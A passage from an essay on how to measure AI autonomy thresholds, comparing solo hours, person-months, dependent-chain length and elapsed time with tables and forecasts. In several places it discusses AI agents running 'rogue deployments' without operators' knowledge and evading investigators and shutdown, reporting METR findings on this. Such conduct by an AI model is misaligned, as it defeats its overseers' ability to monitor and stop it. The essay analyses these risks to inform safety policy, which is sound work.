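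Critics of Naam's comparison have suggested that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible, and much office work depends on unwritten knowledge. For some dangers, though, the longer benchmark figure is the relevant one. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) finds that when progress is easy to check, agents complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, including finding security flaws. Agents are much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary. Models also designed new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, but according to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of them useful. A benchmark horizon may therefore be a fair guide to whether a model can break into servers, but a poor guide to whether it can evade the people looking for it.

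The 50% success rate raises a similar question. In its January note, METR points out that people would hand over some tasks only to a system that succeeds at least 98% of the time. But an attacker with thousands of possible targets could do great damage with a model that succeeds one time in ten. Retrying the same target helps less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI system attempted the same task several times, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

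### Person-months

A small criminal group might know exactly what software it wants but lack the forty programmers to write it. If a model does the programming, the group no longer needs them. The argument for person-months is that a threshold should measure how much missing labour a model can supply.

A threshold in person-months assumes that labour is the main obstacle, which is more plausible for software than for projects that need a laboratory, rare materials or physical access. A developer could reply that the threshold only has to cover projects limited by labour, but the developer should then have other rules for the rest. The threshold would also have to specify the skill, since a month of a virologist's work and a month of data entry are both one person-month.

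The more serious objection is that models can be copied. Once one copy can do one specialist's share of a project, a thousand copies can do the work of a thousand specialists if the work can be divided among them. The number of person-months they can complete then depends on how many copies somebody can pay for, and hardly at all on how capable each copy is.

A threshold that counted person-months by volume of code would count the Craft suite, a set of twelve open-source replacements for programs such as Photoshop and Excel, as centuries of skilled work. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of whether AI coding agents lead customers to build software instead of buying it, counts 2.6 million lines of code in the suite after 12 days of public work. At least 61% of the saved changes credit an AI system. COCOMO's formula for simple projects gives an estimate of roughly 8,000 person-months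 for twelve programs of that combined size, or nearly 700 years of one person's work. Yet according to the suite's own roadmaps, the typical program is only half ready for real use.

Defenders of the unit can answer by adding the price of the work. At the Google engineer's hourly rate that Kwa and colleagues used, a person-month costs about $24,000, so a group with $100,000 can hire about four. If a model did the same work for $240 a month, the group could buy more than 400. That number does measure what the group could newly do, and Anthropic's staff-replacement threshold includes a similar cost condition.

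The price of a given level of capability falls over time. *The Customer Is the Builder* reports that the cheapest run to solve at least 60% of the tasks in one coding benchmark cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025. A model could be below a price-based threshold at release and above it eight months later, even if the model hasn't changed. This would describe the danger accurately, but the developer would have to keep testing models it released long ago.

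### The time a large team needs

Cunningham's proposal to rate tasks by a large team's calendar time would tie a threshold to the work that can't be split among more people. But nobody has measured how long a large team would take on any of METR's tasks. One attempt by fifty people working full time for a month would take 8,350 hours and cost about $1.2 million at the Google engineer's rate. METR's usual four attempts would cost nearly $5 million for a single task. Records of finished projects are cheaper, but they give only an upper limit on the time needed for the longest chain of dependent steps, because the company may have hired too few people or kept them waiting.

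The proposal also assumes that the indivisible part is what stops models. Mertens and colleagues offer some support for this. Under one set of assumptions, the slope of their curve reflects how many steps in a task depend on one another. Success would then fall only slightly with length because long office tasks contain few more dependent steps than short ones. Their findings do not rest on this interpretation. But some short jobs are hard for models too. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which takes no long chain of steps. A threshold for autonomy can miss some kinds of difficulty, but it has to take some account of judgment, because a model would need judgment to evade its operators.

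A large team's calendar time also includes waiting, so a project that consists mostly of waiting looks hard. This flaw is easier to fix, by counting only the working hours in the longest chain of dependent tasks.

### Elapsed time

Many safeguards act only after something has gone wrong, so they work only if people notice in time. METR studied the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. It concluded that agents there plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. How long a harmful project takes matters because defenders need time to investigate it and shut it down.

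Elapsed time is difficult to use for a threshold because it depends on more than the model. METR explains on its time horizons page that it does not publish how long agents take because the time varies greatly with the company hosting the model and the software around it. Elapsed time also varies with the number of copies of the model and with whether the project has to wait for regulators, reviewers or suppliers. The same model can therefore complete a project in a week at one company and in three months at another.

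One answer is that the danger depends on how many copies of a model run and how much computing power they have, so a measure that left these out would be wrong. A developer knows its own computing power and could state the conditions, such as a thousand copies on its own hardware. This works less well once the developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because it no longer knows who runs how many copies.

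A threshold in elapsed time also has to be a maximum, whereas the others are minimums. A model that needs three months for a harmful project is less dangerous than one that needs three days, because defenders have longer to stop it. If a company needs three weeks to find unauthorised agents and another week to shut them down, the sensible threshold is four weeks, and a model crosses it when it could finish a harmful project in less time than that. OpenAI's "critical" level already works this way, since a model reaches it by making progress in less time.

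### Four projects compared

Four invented projects illustrate the differences. In the first, someone labels 10,000 documents at three minutes each, plus ten hours for writing the instructions and merging the results. In the second, a mathematician spends a year proving a conjecture. In the third, 300 people build an operating system in three years. In the fourth, a researcher does ten hours of work to set up and write up a trial that runs for three months.

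| Project | Total work | Longest dependent chain | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 510 hours | 10 hours | None |
| Conjecture | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours | None |
| Operating system | 1.8 million hours | 3,000 hours | None |
| Trial | 10 hours | 10 hours | 3 months |

The next table ranks the projects from longest to shortest by each measure. The elapsed time is for a hypothetical AI system that does the project with 1,000 copies, each working around the clock at five times a person's speed. The chain of 3,000 hours for the operating system is a guess, but it can't be longer than about 6,000 working hours because the team finished in three years. The solo figure for the operating system doesn't account for the savings in coordination or the expert's unfamiliarity with some of the work.

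| Project | One expert's time | Person-months | Large team's calendar time | Elapsed time with 1,000 AI copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 1st (900 years) | 1st (10,800) | 1st (3 years) | 2nd (25 to 40 days) |
| Conjecture | 2nd (1 year) | 2nd (12) | 2nd (1 year) | 3rd (17 days) |
| Labelling | 3rd (3 months) | 3rd (3) | 4th (2 days) | 4th (2 hours) |
| Trial | 4th (10 hours) | 4th (0.06) | 3rd (3 months) | 1st (3 months) |

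A threshold for dangerous autonomy should be sensitive to projects like the operating system and the conjecture. A model that built the operating system would have kept an enormous project coherent through years of human effort, and a model that proved the conjecture would have pursued one line of thought for the equivalent of a year. A model that did the labelling would have shown only that it can repeat a three-minute job many times, while one that ran the trial would have shown that it can do ten hours of work and remember to return to it.

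Solo hours and person-months put the projects in a reasonable order, but they make labelling look too big. By these measures, labelling is a quarter the size of the conjecture and three times a one-month threshold. A company that used labelling as a test would find that a fairly weak model had crossed the threshold. Using the large team's calendar time corrects this, but it wrongly pushes the trial over one month.

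Only the longest dependent chain, counted in working hours, separates the projects cleanly at a threshold of one month, or 167 hours. The operating system and the conjecture are far above it, while labelling and the trial are at ten hours each. If the operating system's chain were 1,000 hours instead of 3,000, it would fall below the conjecture's but still be well above the threshold.

Elapsed time ranks projects in almost the reverse of a sensible order, with the trial on top, and the order changes with the computing power. With 100 copies instead of 1,000, the operating system would take at least 150 days and rank above the trial. Elapsed time measures how quickly a project already assumed to be harmful could happen, so it is no use for deciding which projects show dangerous ability.

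The chain also misses harm that comes from scale. Sending 10,000 tailored fraud messages or checking 10,000 servers for one known weakness has the same structure as labelling 10,000 documents, so each is a ten-hour job when measured by the chain. The priced version of person-months would capture the scale of these tasks.

### Reporting three figures

No single number covers everything, so a developer could separately report the total work, the longest chain of dependent tasks and the waiting time for each project it uses as a test. Anyone could then work out the other measures. The limits on a team's finishing time also apply to AI copies if one divides the total work and the longest chain by the copies' speed relative to a person, then adds the waiting time on that chain.

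The chain can never be longer than the total work, so a rule that requires both to reach 167 hours is the same as a rule about the chain alone, and a rule that requires either one to reach 167 hours is the same as a rule about total work alone. Using both measures matters only if their limits differ. For example, a company could tighten its safeguards when a model completes projects with a chain of 167 hours, or projects with 20,000 hours of total work for less than a stated price. The conjecture and the operating system would meet the first condition. A fraud campaign with 400,000 messages at three minutes each would meet the second, even though no message depends on another.

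The objection is that complicated thresholds are harder to commit to and harder to check. Each extra figure must be estimated, and a company under commercial pressure can settle doubtful estimates in its own favour. The length of the chain is especially easy to skew, because it depends on how cleverly the planners divided the project. Anthropic's condition about doubled progress shows how quickly problems arise, since the company has revised it twice since February. Outsiders find such thresholds even harder to check. In its assessment of Anthropic this autumn, METR noted that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, even for people with access.

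A company could instead commit to one figure and publish the rest. This would keep the threshold simple, and the other figures would let outsiders see when it was misleading. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is a partial example. It reports how much staff use agents, what that costs relative to human labour, how researchers spend their time, how much code they change and how many experiments they run. None of this commits OpenAI to anything, which may be why it was willing to publish so much.

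Checking would also have to take less work. *BRIDGE* (2026) argues that people can't be timed on new benchmarks as fast as the benchmarks appear, and instead predicts human times from how well AI models do on each task. This is convenient for research but a problem for a threshold. If hours come partly from AI results, a task that models often fail will look long, and a model that succeeds at it will seem to have a long horizon for that reason alone. To guard against this, a developer would need a set of directly timed tasks, and METR has the fewest of these among long tasks.

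### How the unit moves the date

*The Customer Is the Builder* fits a trend to METR's data on models released since 2023 and finds that the 50% horizon doubles about every 129 days. On that trend, the horizon reaches a working week in December 2026 and a working month in September 2027. On the slower trend since 2019, it reaches them in November 2027 and November 2028. METR's finding in November that the best models could already do about a week's work agrees with the faster trend.

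The next table starts from a 40-hour horizon in December 2026 and extends the 129-day doubling to the four projects. One column counts total solo hours and the other only the longest chain. Both use the same growth rate from this point, a reasonable starting assumption because Cotra reports that the two measures have been very similar on METR's tasks so far.

| Project | Date by solo hours | Date by longest chain |
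|---|---|---|
| Trial | Already | Already |
| Labelling | April 2028 | Already |
| Conjecture | December 2028 | December 2028 |
| Operating system | Mid-2032 | Early 2029 |

The choice of unit changes the forecast date for the operating system by more than three years. Suppose a company thinks that a model able to build one would need much stronger safeguards, which would take two years to prepare. If it went by solo hours, it would start preparing them in mid-2030. If the chain limits models instead, they would have reached that level more than a year before the company started. Teams of agents have already finished some well-specified projects much longer than their measured horizons, which is a reason to take the earlier date seriously. The unit makes no difference for the conjecture, because nobody can divide the work.

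Other choices move the date less, but by enough to matter. ErnestScribbler found that horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which amounts to about five months at this pace. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% moves the date for a working month from September 2027 to September 2028 on the faster trend, and from November 2028 to August 2030 on the slower one. If a company used horizons from its own workplace, and these were 33 times shorter, as Naam found at OpenAI, the date would be about 21 months later. The delay would be longer if Naam is right that workplace horizons are also growing more slowly.

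These choices change when models reach the threshold, and reaching it later is safer only if the danger also arrives later. A company that switches from benchmark tasks to workplace tasks should expect to lose most of two years' warning about harms that require only checkable work, such as attacks on software.

The dates also assume that each doubling is equally hard to achieve. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI capability has even steps, in the way that one degree Celsius is always the same rise in temperature. Even steps matter for forecasting when models will reach a threshold, but not for the threshold itself, which only has to identify the models above it. According to METR's January note, changing only the setting for how much easier each doubling is than the last can move the arrival of the first automated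 coder in the AI Futures Project's model from 2028 to 2050.

The record so far suggests planning for a threshold to be crossed earlier than the trend predicts. *The Customer Is the Builder* refitted the trend using only models released before February 2025, when the first coding agent of the current kind appeared. All eight later frontier models had longer horizons than this trend predicted, typically by a factor of 3.6. At the current pace, a gap of that size means about eight months less warning.
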